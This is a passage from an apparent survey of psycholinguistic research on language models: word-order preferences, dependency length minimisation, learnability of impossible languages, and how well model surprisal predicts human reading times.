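Length was also the only consistent influence on word order in the study. English speakers tend to mention people and animals before inanimate things, but the models trained on ordinary text showed this tendency reliably only with certain verbs.

### An order that has nothing to do with distance

Models can also acquire word-order preferences that memory limits don't explain. In English we say *these two dogs*, not *two these dogs*, and *two fluffy dogs*, not *fluffy two dogs*. In either order, one modifier is next to the noun and the other is two words away, so the total dependency length is 3.

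Linguists usually use meaning to explain why adjectives go closer to the noun than numbers do. In *two fluffy dogs*, the adjective picks out a kind of dog and the number counts dogs of that kind. About 82% of languages in a sample of 576 follow this order, and people learning invented languages tend to adopt it even when they have only seen one modifier at a time.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave transformers a similar task. In 100 million words and word pieces of English Wikipedia, they replaced every noun phrase in which their parser found two or more modifiers (demonstratives such as *these*, numbers and adjectives) with versions that kept only one, such as *these dogs* and *two dogs*. This changed 148,367 of about six million sentences.

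They then trained five models at each of three sizes and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases with two modifiers. Random guessing would pick the human-like order half the time.

| Parameters | Human-like order preferred | *These two dogs* type only |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% |

The larger models were also no better at predicting ordinary text, so we can learn little from the comparison about how size matters when models have enough data to benefit from being larger.

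Information locality predicts that the words most strongly associated with a noun will be closest to it, but this did not explain the models' choices in individual phrases. Predictions based on association agreed with the models only 52% to 54% of the time, and where the correlation differed from zero, it was slightly in the wrong direction. On average, though, adjectives in the training text had the strongest association with their nouns, followed by numbers and then demonstratives.

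The filtered text still contained phrases such as *the two dogs*, because the filter did not count *the* as a modifier. A model could have learned that *these* behaves like *the* and so belongs at the front. That would help explain the 94%, but it also predicts a strong preference for *these fluffy dogs*, where the models' preference was weakest and where people in comparable experiments tend to show their strongest.

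So the source of the preference is still unknown. The experiment can't rule out a bias of the models' own, because it didn't include a version of the text in which the remaining evidence pointed the other way. Indirect evidence is still the more likely source, because ordinary English contains so much information about how these words behave. The result shows that a model can prefer an order it has never seen even when that order doesn't shorten dependencies. A preference that survives filtering, as in the dative study, is therefore poor evidence for a memory limit.

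### Networks that have never seen human text

A network that develops a preference for short dependencies without any human text cannot have copied it from people. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) tested for such a preference in pairs of small recurrent networks, one acting as a speaker and the other as a listener.

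The speaker receives a meaning, such as one character by a frozen river chasing another, and produces a sentence. The listener has to recover the meaning from that sentence. The meaning is a set of labelled slots with no order, so the speaker has no input order to copy.

Zhang and colleagues based their two languages, one verb-first and one verb-last, on those that Fedzechkina and colleagues had taught to people. The subject and object can again come in either order, and the description of every scene has one short phrase and one long one.

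The networks first learned from examples in which short and long dependencies were equally common. They then communicated with each other, and the speaker was rewarded according to how well the listener recovered the meaning. During this second stage, the speaker's mixture of word orders could depart from the original one.

After the first stage, the speaker networks still used the two orders about equally often. They matched the distribution in their training sentences and added no preference. This stage is more like a language model's pretraining than the second stage is, because the speakers learn to predict the next word of given sentences.

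The word orders used during communication depended on the range of meanings. In the first experiment, the long phrase was sometimes the subject and sometimes the object, so speakers had to switch between orders to keep dependencies short. Instead, each settled on a single order, some always putting the subject first and others the object, which left about half of all sentences with long dependencies. The people in Fedzechkina's experiment faced the same conflict but still shortened dependencies.

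In the second experiment, only the subject was ever long, so a single fixed order could also keep dependencies short. The results in the verb-first language appeared to support dependency length minimisation. By the end, 89% of the speakers' sentences had short dependencies, and speakers favoured them in 38 of 40 training runs. The preference became stronger when the researchers hid a tenth of the words from the listener or halved the size of the speaker's internal layer.

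In the verb-last language, however, the speakers came to favour long dependencies, because they were putting the short phrase first in both languages. Dependencies are shorter when the short phrase is next to the verb, as in the example of the Mountie and the hunter.

A rule of putting short phrases first has the same effect as a rule of keeping dependencies short when the phrases follow the verb, but the two rules conflict when the phrases come before it. Because objects normally follow verbs in English, much of the evidence from English doesn't show which rule a model is following. For example, a preference for *gave the dog a very old bone* is consistent with both.

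Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short opening phrase gives a recurrent speaker a simpler start, but they did not test this by examining the networks' internal states. The GRU, another recurrent network with gates like an LSTM's, also favoured short before long in the verb-last language, but on average it had almost no preference in the verb-first language, so the strength of the bias depends on the network's design. The listeners showed little sign of a memory problem. During the first stage, they were slightly more accurate on languages with long dependencies.

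### Listeners who guess early

The third experiment changed the listener. Instead of waiting for the end of the sentence, it had to guess the entire meaning after every word. The reward for a sentence of n words was the average over all those guesses:

reward = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)] / n

R(t) is the log probability the listener assigns to the correct meaning after t words, summed over the parts of the meaning. A sentence scores higher if it lets the listener guess correctly sooner.

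With this reward, speakers favoured short dependencies in both languages. They produced sentences with short dependencies more often than speakers whose listeners waited, by about 35 percentage points in the verb-first language and 48 in the verb-last one. A general rule of putting short phrases first cannot explain the verb-last result, because speakers were now putting the long phrase first.

Zhang and colleagues think that short dependencies reduce the listener's temporary uncertainty by bringing the verb and its two main nouns together. This can't be the full explanation for the verb-last language, where putting the long phrase first adds more uncertainty than putting the short noun first. The main nouns are harder to guess than the modifiers. Each main noun is one of ten, which is about 3.3 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely, while the three words that modify the long phrase's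 noun account for about 5.2 bits together. If the long phrase comes first, the listener waits four more words for the short noun, which adds 4 × 3.3, or about 13 bits summed over the sentence. If the short noun comes first, each word of the long phrase arrives one word later, which adds only 3.3 + 5.2, or about 8.5 bits.

A listener with perfect memory would therefore do better with the short phrase first, even in the verb-last language. This advantage shrinks but does not disappear when some nouns are much more common than others, as they were in the experiment. Yet the speakers put the long phrase first, so something about how these networks learn or remember must also matter. The listener may gradually lose the early noun while reading the long phrase, which would be a real effect of limited memory, but the experiment did not test this.

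The result is still the best evidence here that a preference for short dependencies can develop without human text. It supports the idea that the networks have a bias of their own, produced by their design and the reward together. It is less clear that this applies to language models. Pretraining does involve prediction after every word, but the model predicts the next word in a fixed text and gets no reward for choosing sentences that a listener can interpret early. The third experiment also used only the simplest recurrent networks, because the GRU pairs did not learn to communicate reliably with the early-guessing listener. Zhang and colleagues could not get transformers to work in their simulations. They predict that transformers would not share the short-first bias but might develop short dependencies with an early-guessing listener.

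### Why earlier simulations disagreed

In *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) reported a clear preference for short dependencies without any such listener. Their LSTM networks described routes on a grid. In one language, the words for each part of the route stayed together, as in *first left first 2* for two steps left. In the other, a speaker could also split them around the words for another part, as in *first left second right second 1 first 2* for two steps left and then one step right.

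The networks learned the first language faster, even in control versions with the same number of possible sentences for each route. Chaabouni and colleagues then passed the second language down through several generations of networks, each learning from the one before. Split and unsplit descriptions were equally common at first, but unsplit ones came to dominate.

The networks may have kept the words together to avoid distance between them, or to stay closer to the order of the input, since the route they received was a sequence with the two steps next to each other. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection, and their unordered meanings remove the problem. The studies also measure different things. Splitting a phrase in two is a more drastic change than swapping a short phrase with a long one, so a network could avoid splitting phrases without having a preference about how short and long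 ones are ordered.

Experiments with artificial languages have also given mixed results for other word orders. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, found little preference in LSTMs and a clear one in transformers, but neither architecture's preferences matched the word orders common in real languages.

Yiyun Zhao's 2022 doctoral thesis, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, tested transformers already trained on human text. The models preferred human-like word orders in English, consistent with short dependencies, but showed no such preference when producing sentences in an artificial language partly based on English. Zhao attributed this mainly to transformers' lack of an explicit memory limit. Whatever the reason, the result favours distribution matching, because a general limit or bias should have affected the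 artificial language too.

People do shorten dependencies in a new language, but their preference also depends on experience. Zhao, Torres and Fedzechkina (2021), in *Preferences for shorter dependencies in miniature language learning*, found that it varies with the statistics of the learner's native language. Some of the human preference may therefore come from exposure to text and speech, so the fact that a model learned its preference distinguishes it less clearly from people.

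## Do models find unnatural languages harder to learn?

Researchers can test how easily a model learns a language, as well as what it prefers once trained. If memory limits shaped human languages and models share those limits, models should find languages that exceed them harder to learn. A model without such limits should learn an unnatural language as easily as English, provided the two are equally predictable.

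This question became a public dispute in 2023, when the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that systems such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They cited a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. It trained recurrent networks on unnatural text, including partly reversed sentences, and found that the networks still learned to match verbs with their subjects. Chomsky attributes the limits on human languages to an innate grammar, not to working memory, and most later experiments test that claim. They are evidence about memory only when the unnatural language moves related words further apart.

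### Impossible and implausible languages

Researchers call a language impossible if people could not acquire it as a native language. They have no agreed list of such languages, so they use extreme cases, such as languages with shuffled sentences or with rules that depend on counting words.

An implausible language breaks a pattern that most languages follow, but a child could perhaps learn it. For example, languages that put the verb before the object overwhelmingly have prepositions, so a version of English with *the chair on* instead of *on the chair* would be implausible. Linguists call a word order unattested if they have never found it in any language.

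In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) use "impossible" more narrowly, for languages that violate an innate bias specific to language. By that definition, a language that only strained people's memory would not be impossible, because memory is not specific to language.

### One sentence, six ways

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made impossible languages by applying a fixed procedure to every sentence of BabyLM, the collection that Yao and colleagues also used. GPT-2 splits text into word pieces, so *He cleans his very messy bookshelf.* becomes nine pieces, with three for *bookshelf* and one for the full stop.

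| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | The same scramble within each group of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
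| Even–odd | Every other piece, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversal | Last piece to first | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Counting rule | The verb loses its ending, and a marker, S, follows four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

Kallini and colleagues also used local shuffles with groups of five and ten, a language that reversed only part of each sentence, and a counting rule based on word pieces instead of words. The counting languages had their own control, in which the marker came straight after the verb.

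### Perplexity and minimal pairs

The usual measure of learning is perplexity, which is calculated from a model's average surprisal on text it has not seen:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word piece)

A model that averages 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually track it throughout training to see how quickly it falls.

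Perplexity depends on how predictable the language is as well as on how well the model has learned it. Even a perfect model of fair coin tosses has a perplexity of 2. Likewise, putting nine different word pieces in random order can raise a sentence's surprisal by as much as log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, which no amount of learning can remove. High perplexity on randomly shuffled text is therefore not evidence that the language is hard to learn. The other rules in the table avoid most of this problem because they are reversible. Each altered sentence is exactly as probable in its own language as the original was in English, so a perfect model would do equally well on both.

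A more specific test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as the order of a verb and its object. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to the sentence that follows the rules of its training language, so guessing would pass half the time.

### GPT-2 and impossible English

Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch five times on each language. In the shuffle group, ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The even–odd language and the shuffle in groups of three came closest, followed by shuffles in larger groups, the fixed shuffles and finally the random shuffle. Reversed text was much closer to its control, and the counting languages were closer still.

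The models learned the counting rules, but they predicted the marker in the right place less confidently than the control model predicted it right after the verb. When the researchers replaced a model's internal values for a singular subject with those for a plural one, the predicted marker changed. In all three languages, the models moved information about the subject to the last position before the marker in much the same way, but the control model learned to do this sooner.

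Kallini and colleagues think these results reflect a bias towards information locality, which shuffling disrupts by separating words that predict each other. That would explain why reversal has only a small effect, since it keeps every pair of words the same distance apart. Success on reversed text therefore doesn't count against a memory limit that depends on distance.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger effect of reversal. GPT-2's final loss, a measure of average surprisal, was 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. But the experiment used only one training run per language, and neither Kallini and colleagues nor Ziv and colleagues found a difference nearly this large.

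### Predictability from nearby words

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) tested the locality explanation directly in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*. They used only reversible rules to make 123 altered versions of a newspaper corpus, and measured the local entropy of each, which is the average uncertainty about the next word given only the last few words. Local entropy is a simple case of lossy-context surprisal in which the reader remembers those few words perfectly and nothing before them.

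Local entropy, the uncertainty about the next word given the three before it, was 2.92 for the original text and 2.98 for reversed text. It rose to 3.68 when words were shuffled within groups of three, 4.03 within groups of seven, and 4.60 when a fixed shuffle was applied to the whole sentence. These differences accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well small transformers and LSTMs predicted the texts.

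Shuffling larger groups also makes the rule more complicated, so this experiment alone can't show whether locality or complexity caused the difficulty. Someya and colleagues therefore trained networks on 225 artificial languages generated by simple random machines, with no shuffling rule to learn. Networks again did worse on languages with higher local entropy. This evidence is still correlational, but it's harder to attribute to the complexity of a shuffling rule.

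### Twelve languages, then nine

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in 12 languages from four families, because English might be unusual. They used translations of the same sentences (about ten million words in English) so that every language had the same content.

In 11 of the 12 languages, GPT-2 had lower average perplexity on natural text than on any altered version at every point measured during training. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring word pieces gave slightly lower perplexity than natural text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the other differences also faded by the end of training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

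The separation was weaker when Yang and colleagues compared all the languages together. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A classifier that used perplexity to tell natural from impossible languages scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect and calling every language impossible would score just under 0.5. This comparison is weak evidence about learning limits, because natural languages also differ from one another in perplexity, and Arabic's higher perplexity doesn't mean that it is nearly impossible for children to learn.

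Ziv and colleagues found stronger evidence against the idea that models find unnatural languages harder to learn. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each, and compared each language only with its own altered versions. The natural text was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance, and in most cases the two learning curves were nearly identical.

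Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of alterations. Full reversal and swapping only the first and third words of a sentence both do little to separate related words, and natural text was easier in only two of nine languages for each. When the researchers swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, natural text was easier in eight of nine. But a fixed shuffle of whole sentences was not consistently harder than natural text in this study, although Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had both found it much harder.

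How the text was divided may explain some of this. Ziv and colleagues divided it at spaces, which keeps words whole, while the other two teams mostly used word pieces. Shuffling word pieces can scatter *bookshelf* across a sentence as *books*, *he* and *lf*, and pieces of the same word predict each other especially well. Some of the difficulty in the earlier studies may therefore come from broken words rather than broken syntax. Shuffling the same text by whole words and by word pieces would show how much this matters.

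Ziv and colleagues mention the units, the amount of text and the training settings as possible causes, but argue that a meaningful measure of learnability should not be so sensitive to such details. This is a fair objection to using GPT-2's learning curves to explain why some languages exist and others don't.

### Implausible word orders

Shuffling is a crude test for syntactic preferences. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) made subtler changes to English and Japanese. Each altered language reversed a single pattern, such as the order of verb and object or of preposition and noun phrase. Some of these changes lengthen dependencies, as in the earlier example of *walked school to*, so the altered languages test for a memory-based preference better than reversed English does.

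The researchers trained GPT-2 and a model that fills in blanks on 100 million words of each language. By the end of training, perplexity was significantly worse in only one of the ten altered languages, English with verbs and objects swapped. Over all of training, the five altered versions of English were each harder than the original, but none of the Japanese ones were.

The difference was more consistent on minimal pairs. The models learned all the altered orders, but in all ten comparisons they chose the correct order less often over the course of training than models trained on the natural languages. The blank-filling model showed this disadvantage too, although McInnerney and colleagues had found no delay in such a model when they moved useful symbols further back. A preference for consistent word order may therefore have a different source from the locality bias they observed.

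Xu and colleagues warn that errors in the altered text could explain some or all of their results. Only English with verbs and objects swapped showed a significant difference in final perplexity, and about a quarter of the program's swaps in that language did not match a human annotator's.

Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases in four languages. All five fixed orders they tried, including two that linguists have not found in any language, had lower perplexity than the natural text, because fixing the order made the text more predictable. Even the usual English order had lower perplexity once a program applied it everywhere, since this removed exceptions such as *a beautiful five days*.

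Minimal pairs again gave a different result. Models trained on natural text chose the order they were trained on more reliably than models trained on the two unattested orders did. In English and Chinese, however, natural text had the same advantage over orders that are common in other languages, such as the Italian-style *the three books interesting*. The advantage may therefore reflect the quality of unaltered text more than whether an order occurs in human languages.

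### Are the hard languages just complicated?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the hard languages in these studies are hard for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no structure to learn. A fixed shuffle amounts to many random languages, one for each sentence length, so it takes longer to learn than a single language. They also point out that any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. In their view, the informative result is that models learn reversed text and several other impossible languages about as easily as natural ones, which suggests that models lack the innate biases of human learners. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) similarly attributes the differences in difficulty to computational complexity unrelated to language.

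Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who helped write the 2024 study, think that models and people share some learning biases. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they stress that every impossible version of English in that study was harder for models to learn than English. They describe the biases as soft, meaning that they make some languages easier to learn without ruling others out. A model can have such biases, including one for information locality, and still learn languages that no human community would speak.

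Bowers and Mitchell are right about the random shuffle and largely right about the fixed one. Their explanation works less well for the artificial languages of McInnerney and colleagues. GPT-2 learned these languages more slowly than their controls, even though they had a simple, regular structure and contained the same symbols. The principle that every learner must do badly on something also does not predict Someya and colleagues' finding that difficulty increases as nearby words become less informative.

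The argument from successful learning also assumes that people would fail. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real Italian rules and impossible ones based on word position. Futrell and Mahowald note that people learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. *Large language models are not about natural language* emphasises that a brain network involving Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the two. Both findings can be true, but if people can learn an impossible rule, we can't dismiss a model just because it learns one too. Adults in a laboratory may also learn differently from children at home, and it would be unethical to test this by raising a child on an impossible language.

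There is therefore reasonable support for Futrell and Mahowald's more modest claim that models have some biases that suit human language, although Ziv and colleagues' results show that the effect is not robust. These biases need not have the same cause in models as in people.

### A learning bias is not a memory limit

Training can overcome a learning bias, but a memory limit should remain even after training. Fluent English speakers, for example, still lose track of a sentence with several clauses nested inside each other.

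The experiment by McInnerney and colleagues distinguishes slow learning from an inability to use distant symbols. Their most demanding language interleaved nine independent sequences, so the useful symbols were always at least nine places back. GPT-2 still came within 1% of the lowest possible loss, so whatever slowed its learning did not prevent it from using distant symbols afterwards. The delay also cannot come from more practice with short dependencies, as it might in natural text, because all the dependencies in each of these languages were the same length.

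It remains unclear why Kallini et al. and Someya et al. found performance differences that lasted to the end of training. Some of these differences might have disappeared with longer training. Kallini et al. trained their models for about 2,000 steps, while McInnerney et al. saw large differences during the first 5,000 steps on much simpler languages, although the two set-ups are too different to compare directly.

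Training a model from scratch on an altered language also can't show whether ordinary text gives a model a human-like limit, because the model was never trained on ordinary text. Testing that requires training a model on human language first and then on an unnatural one. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, where they took versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that had already been trained on trillions of words and trained them further on altered versions of BabyLM. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control.

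| Model | Parameters | Partial reversal | Even–odd | Fixed shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 9.9% | 30.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 7.6% | 17.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 6.9% | 15.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 5.5% | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 4.7% | 12.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 2.9% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order. The table only weakly supports size as the cause. The smallest Qwen model did better on the altered languages than the larger Llama models, and the penalty for a fixed shuffle hardly changed between Qwen's 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions. The model families also differ in their training text and in how they split words into pieces.

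The small penalties are more informative about inherited limits. These models had been trained on huge amounts of text in which related words are mostly close together. If this training had given them a human-like inability to connect distant words, the even–odd language should have been very hard for them, because it moves neighbouring words half a sentence apart. Yet the 14-billion-parameter model's perplexity was only 10% higher, or about 0.14 bits per word piece. This is evidence against a severe limit, but not against a mild one. Perplexity also averages over many words that are easy to predict without information from distant words.

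### Adding human-like limits

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose reducing models' near-perfect memory for earlier text. They hope the models will then favour nearby words more strongly and better distinguish possible from impossible languages.

*Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) had already tested a version of this idea, starting from the artificial grammar of White and Cotterell. The experiment varied six choices, such as whether the object comes before the verb and whether the language has prepositions or postpositions, which gave 64 languages. The sentences were equally probable under every version of the grammar, so any difference in perplexity had to come from the model.

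The researchers trained 23 types of model on each language and compared the results with the word orders of 1,616 real languages. A model whose biases resemble those that shaped human languages should have lower perplexity on the more common word orders. Most types did, to some extent. The match was generally better for models that predicted grammatical structure along with the words, particularly if they built that structure by a method that makes centre embedding hard to process, as it is for people.

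The evidence for memory limits was weaker. Kuribayashi and colleagues ranked simple recurrent networks as the most memory-limited, followed by LSTMs and then transformers. Across all the models, a stronger limit did not significantly improve the match with real languages. It did when they excluded the models that treated grammatical structure as part of the text, but those were the models in which a stronger limit had shown no benefit. The architectures also differ in more than memory, so even the positive result might have another cause. No model reproduced how common the different orders of subject, object and verb are, which suggests that predictability only partly explains those orders. Tests of memory-limited models on human reading times compare the models with people more directly.

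## Do model predictions match human reading of ordinary text?

Psychologists have recorded how long people take to read each word of whole stories, newspaper articles and a novel. If a model's probabilities are close to a reader's expectations, its surprisal should be high where readers slow down.

### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the time a word takes to read depends on its surprisal. In Levy's version, a reader has many possible interpretations of an unfinished sentence in mind, each with some probability. A new word rules some of them out, and the reader has to redistribute the probability among the rest. The effort depends on how much the probabilities change:

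change = Σ p(i | after) log₂ [p(i | after) / p(i | before)]

The sum runs over the interpretations, i. Suppose that each interpretation specifies the next word. When a word appears, the interpretations that specified it all become more probable by the same factor, 1 / p(word), so the sum equals −log₂ p(word), the word's surprisal. For instance, if a word rules out interpretations that held three quarters of the probability, each remaining one becomes four times as probable, and the surprisal is 2 bits.

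This derivation puts no limit on the reader's memory, so the theory in this form describes a reader who can keep track of every interpretation.

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) compared surprisal and probability as predictors of reading time on six English datasets with more than 2.2 million measurements. Surprisal predicted reading times better, and overall the relationship was close to a straight line. This fits surprisal theory, which predicts that the difference between probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 matters as much as the difference between 1/10 and 1/100, since both are about 3.3 bits. A competing view is that readers prepare likely words in advance and save time in proportion to the word's probability. On that view, the difference between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 should hardly matter, because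 the reader would have prepared very little in either case.

### How researchers record reading

In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. Eye tracking lets people read normally while a camera follows their gaze, which rests on a word for a moment (a fixation) and then jumps to another. It gives several measures for each word:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on the word.
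- Gaze duration adds up all the fixations before the eyes first leave the word.
- Go-past duration runs from the first fixation until the eyes move beyond the word, and includes any time spent looking back.
- Total reading time also includes later returns to the word.

Researchers usually treat the first two as early measures, which mostly reflect recognising the word, and total reading time as a late measure that also reflects understanding the sentence.

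The same few collections appear in most of the studies.

| Collection | Text | Readers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 10 English stories, 10,245 words | 181 | Self-paced reading |
| Dundee | 67 English newspaper editorials, 51,501 words | 10 | Eye tracking |
| GECO | An Agatha Christie novel in English, 56,441 words | 14 | Eye tracking |
| Provo | 55 short English passages, 2,746 words | 84 | Eye tracking |
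| MECO | 12 encyclopaedia-style articles in each of 13 languages | 29 to 54 per language | Eye tracking |

### Measuring the gain in fit

Long words and rare words take longer to read whatever the context, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. To separate these effects, researchers fit two statistical models, called regressions, to the same reading times:

baseline: time = a + b × length + c × rarity

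full: time = a + b × length + c × rarity + d × surprisal

They usually add the same properties of the previous word or two, because a difficult word can also slow down reading of the next one. They then calculate how probable people's actual reading times are under each regression, preferably using data not used for fitting. The gain in fit is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first, often averaged over words. A language model with a larger gain better matches human readers.

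*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that adding surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration only slightly. The log-likelihood gains were between 0.012 and 0.040 per word, which made a typical measurement about 1% to 4% more probable. Gains of this size can be statistically reliable over thousands of words and are useful for ranking models, but they do not mean that a model explains most of what readers do.

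### Eleven languages and a Japanese exception

Wilcox and colleagues used the MECO data for eleven languages, including Korean, Turkish, Finnish and Hebrew. They calculated surprisal with mGPT, a transformer trained on many languages, and with smaller models trained on one language each. Surprisal from mGPT improved predictions of gaze duration and total reading time in all eleven languages. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to gaze duration on the word itself and up to 2 milliseconds on the next word. In the earlier example, *gravel* had 8 bits more surprisal than *tea* after *She poured the*, so readers would look at it for roughly 16 to 32 milliseconds longer, in addition to any effect of length or rarity.

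Surprisal therefore helps to predict reading in very different languages, but a better language model doesn't always give a better fit. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) tested 111 models of English and 111 of Japanese, from simple counts of word strings to transformers. In English, models with lower perplexity fit gaze durations better, with a rank correlation of −0.87. In Japanese, this was true only among the weaker models, with a perplexity above 400. Among the rest, models with lower perplexity fit worse. The model that best fit the Japanese data was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the training text for 1,000 updates, while others were trained for 100,000.

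Surprisal from every Japanese model still improved predictions of reading time, so the result is not a counterexample to surprisal theory. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model to spread surprisal evenly across a sentence, whereas Japanese readers' gaze durations are uneven. The Japanese data also included only 6,009 measurements, compared with 214,955 for English, and covered short phrases instead of single words. But an explanation specific to Japanese became less convincing when the same reversal appeared in English.

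### When better prediction gives worse fit

Until about 2020, studies of English mostly found that models that predicted text better also fit reading times better. This pattern did not hold for larger transformers. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared seventeen models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the smallest model fit best and each larger one fit worse, both for self-paced reading of Natural Stories and for eye tracking of the Dundee editorials.

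Larger models often train on more text, so the same researchers next examined the amount of training. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used eight Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. For most of the models, the fit to human reading times improved until they had seen about two billion word pieces, and then declined. Size made no consistent difference at the peak, but by the end of training, after 300 billion word pieces, the larger models fit worse.

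A model can also be too weak to match human reading well. Oh and Schuler trained eight smaller models, and the smallest matched readers less well even after thorough training. The match also peaks at two billion word pieces of training, which is still far more language than a child encounters by the age of twelve.

### Rare words

Most of the reversal comes from uncommon words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) sorted the words of four English collections into five groups by frequency. In every collection, the reversal was strongest among the rarest fifth. Larger models gave these words especially low surprisal, so the regressions predicted that people would read them faster than they actually did.

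The order in which models learn words explains the timing. In the first 256 steps of training, Pythia models of all sizes mainly learned to predict frequent words. They then learned rarer words, which at first improved the fit to human reading times. From about step 2,000, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones did, and their errors in predicting those times grew faster.

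Oh and Schuler had already found that names, other nouns and adjectives were among the worst cases. After *Elvis*, a large model can give *Presley* a very high probability, but people tend to read names more slowly than ordinary nouns. For most of these groups, average surprisal was more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest.

The mismatch on rare words also causes part of the mismatch on common ones. Larger models produce lower surprisal overall, so the regression compensates by assigning more milliseconds to each bit. But models of all sizes give similar surprisal to common words such as *might*, so the regression for a larger model overestimates how long people spend reading them.

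### Models that resemble simple word counts

An n-gram model predicts words from counts of short word sequences. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a unigram model uses only each word's overall frequency. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect statistics this simple. A transformer would then predict reading times best at the stage of training when its predictions most resemble those of an n-gram model, and less well once it has learned more complex patterns.

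They first calculated n-gram surprisal from very large collections of text, some with trillions of words. Counts of single words and pairs matched reading times in Provo better than counts of longer strings did. They then followed three families of transformers through training. For each saved copy, they measured how closely its surprisal matched bigram surprisal and how closely it matched human gaze durations. The two measures rose and fell together, and for Pythia their correlation was 0.99 in Provo and 0.97 in GECO.

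These correlations make the evidence look stronger than it is. Saved copies of the same model are not independent, and any two quantities that rise and then fall over training will be strongly correlated. Michaelov and Levy also compared surprisal with reading times without controlling for word length. Frequent words tend to be short, so if a model's surprisal resembles word frequency, some of its fit to reading times comes from the effect of length.

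Results from Chinese give the proposal mixed support. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. Surprisal improved the fit in all three, although two earlier studies of Chinese had found no reliable effect. For encyclopaedia-style passages, the gain in fit to total reading time was 100 for the smallest model and 28 for the largest. For news reports, the gain peaked at a middle size. For both kinds of text, copies of the models that stayed closer to n-gram statistics fit better. But for a detective novel, the largest model fit best, and the n-gram account did not explain the pattern. Genre alone is unlikely to explain this exception, because Oh, Yue and Schuler had found the reversal among English readers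 of a detective novel.

A bigram model predicts each word from only the one before it. Michaelov and Levy favour timing as the explanation for its success, rather than readers forgetting the rest of the sentence almost immediately. Readers' eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, but the brain response associated with activating a word's meaning occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. When the eyes move on, the reader may not yet have combined the previous word with the rest of the sentence. Readers could still remember the earlier words but not have had time to use them, so a good fit from a model that uses little context is ambiguous evidence about human memory.

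### Superhuman memory

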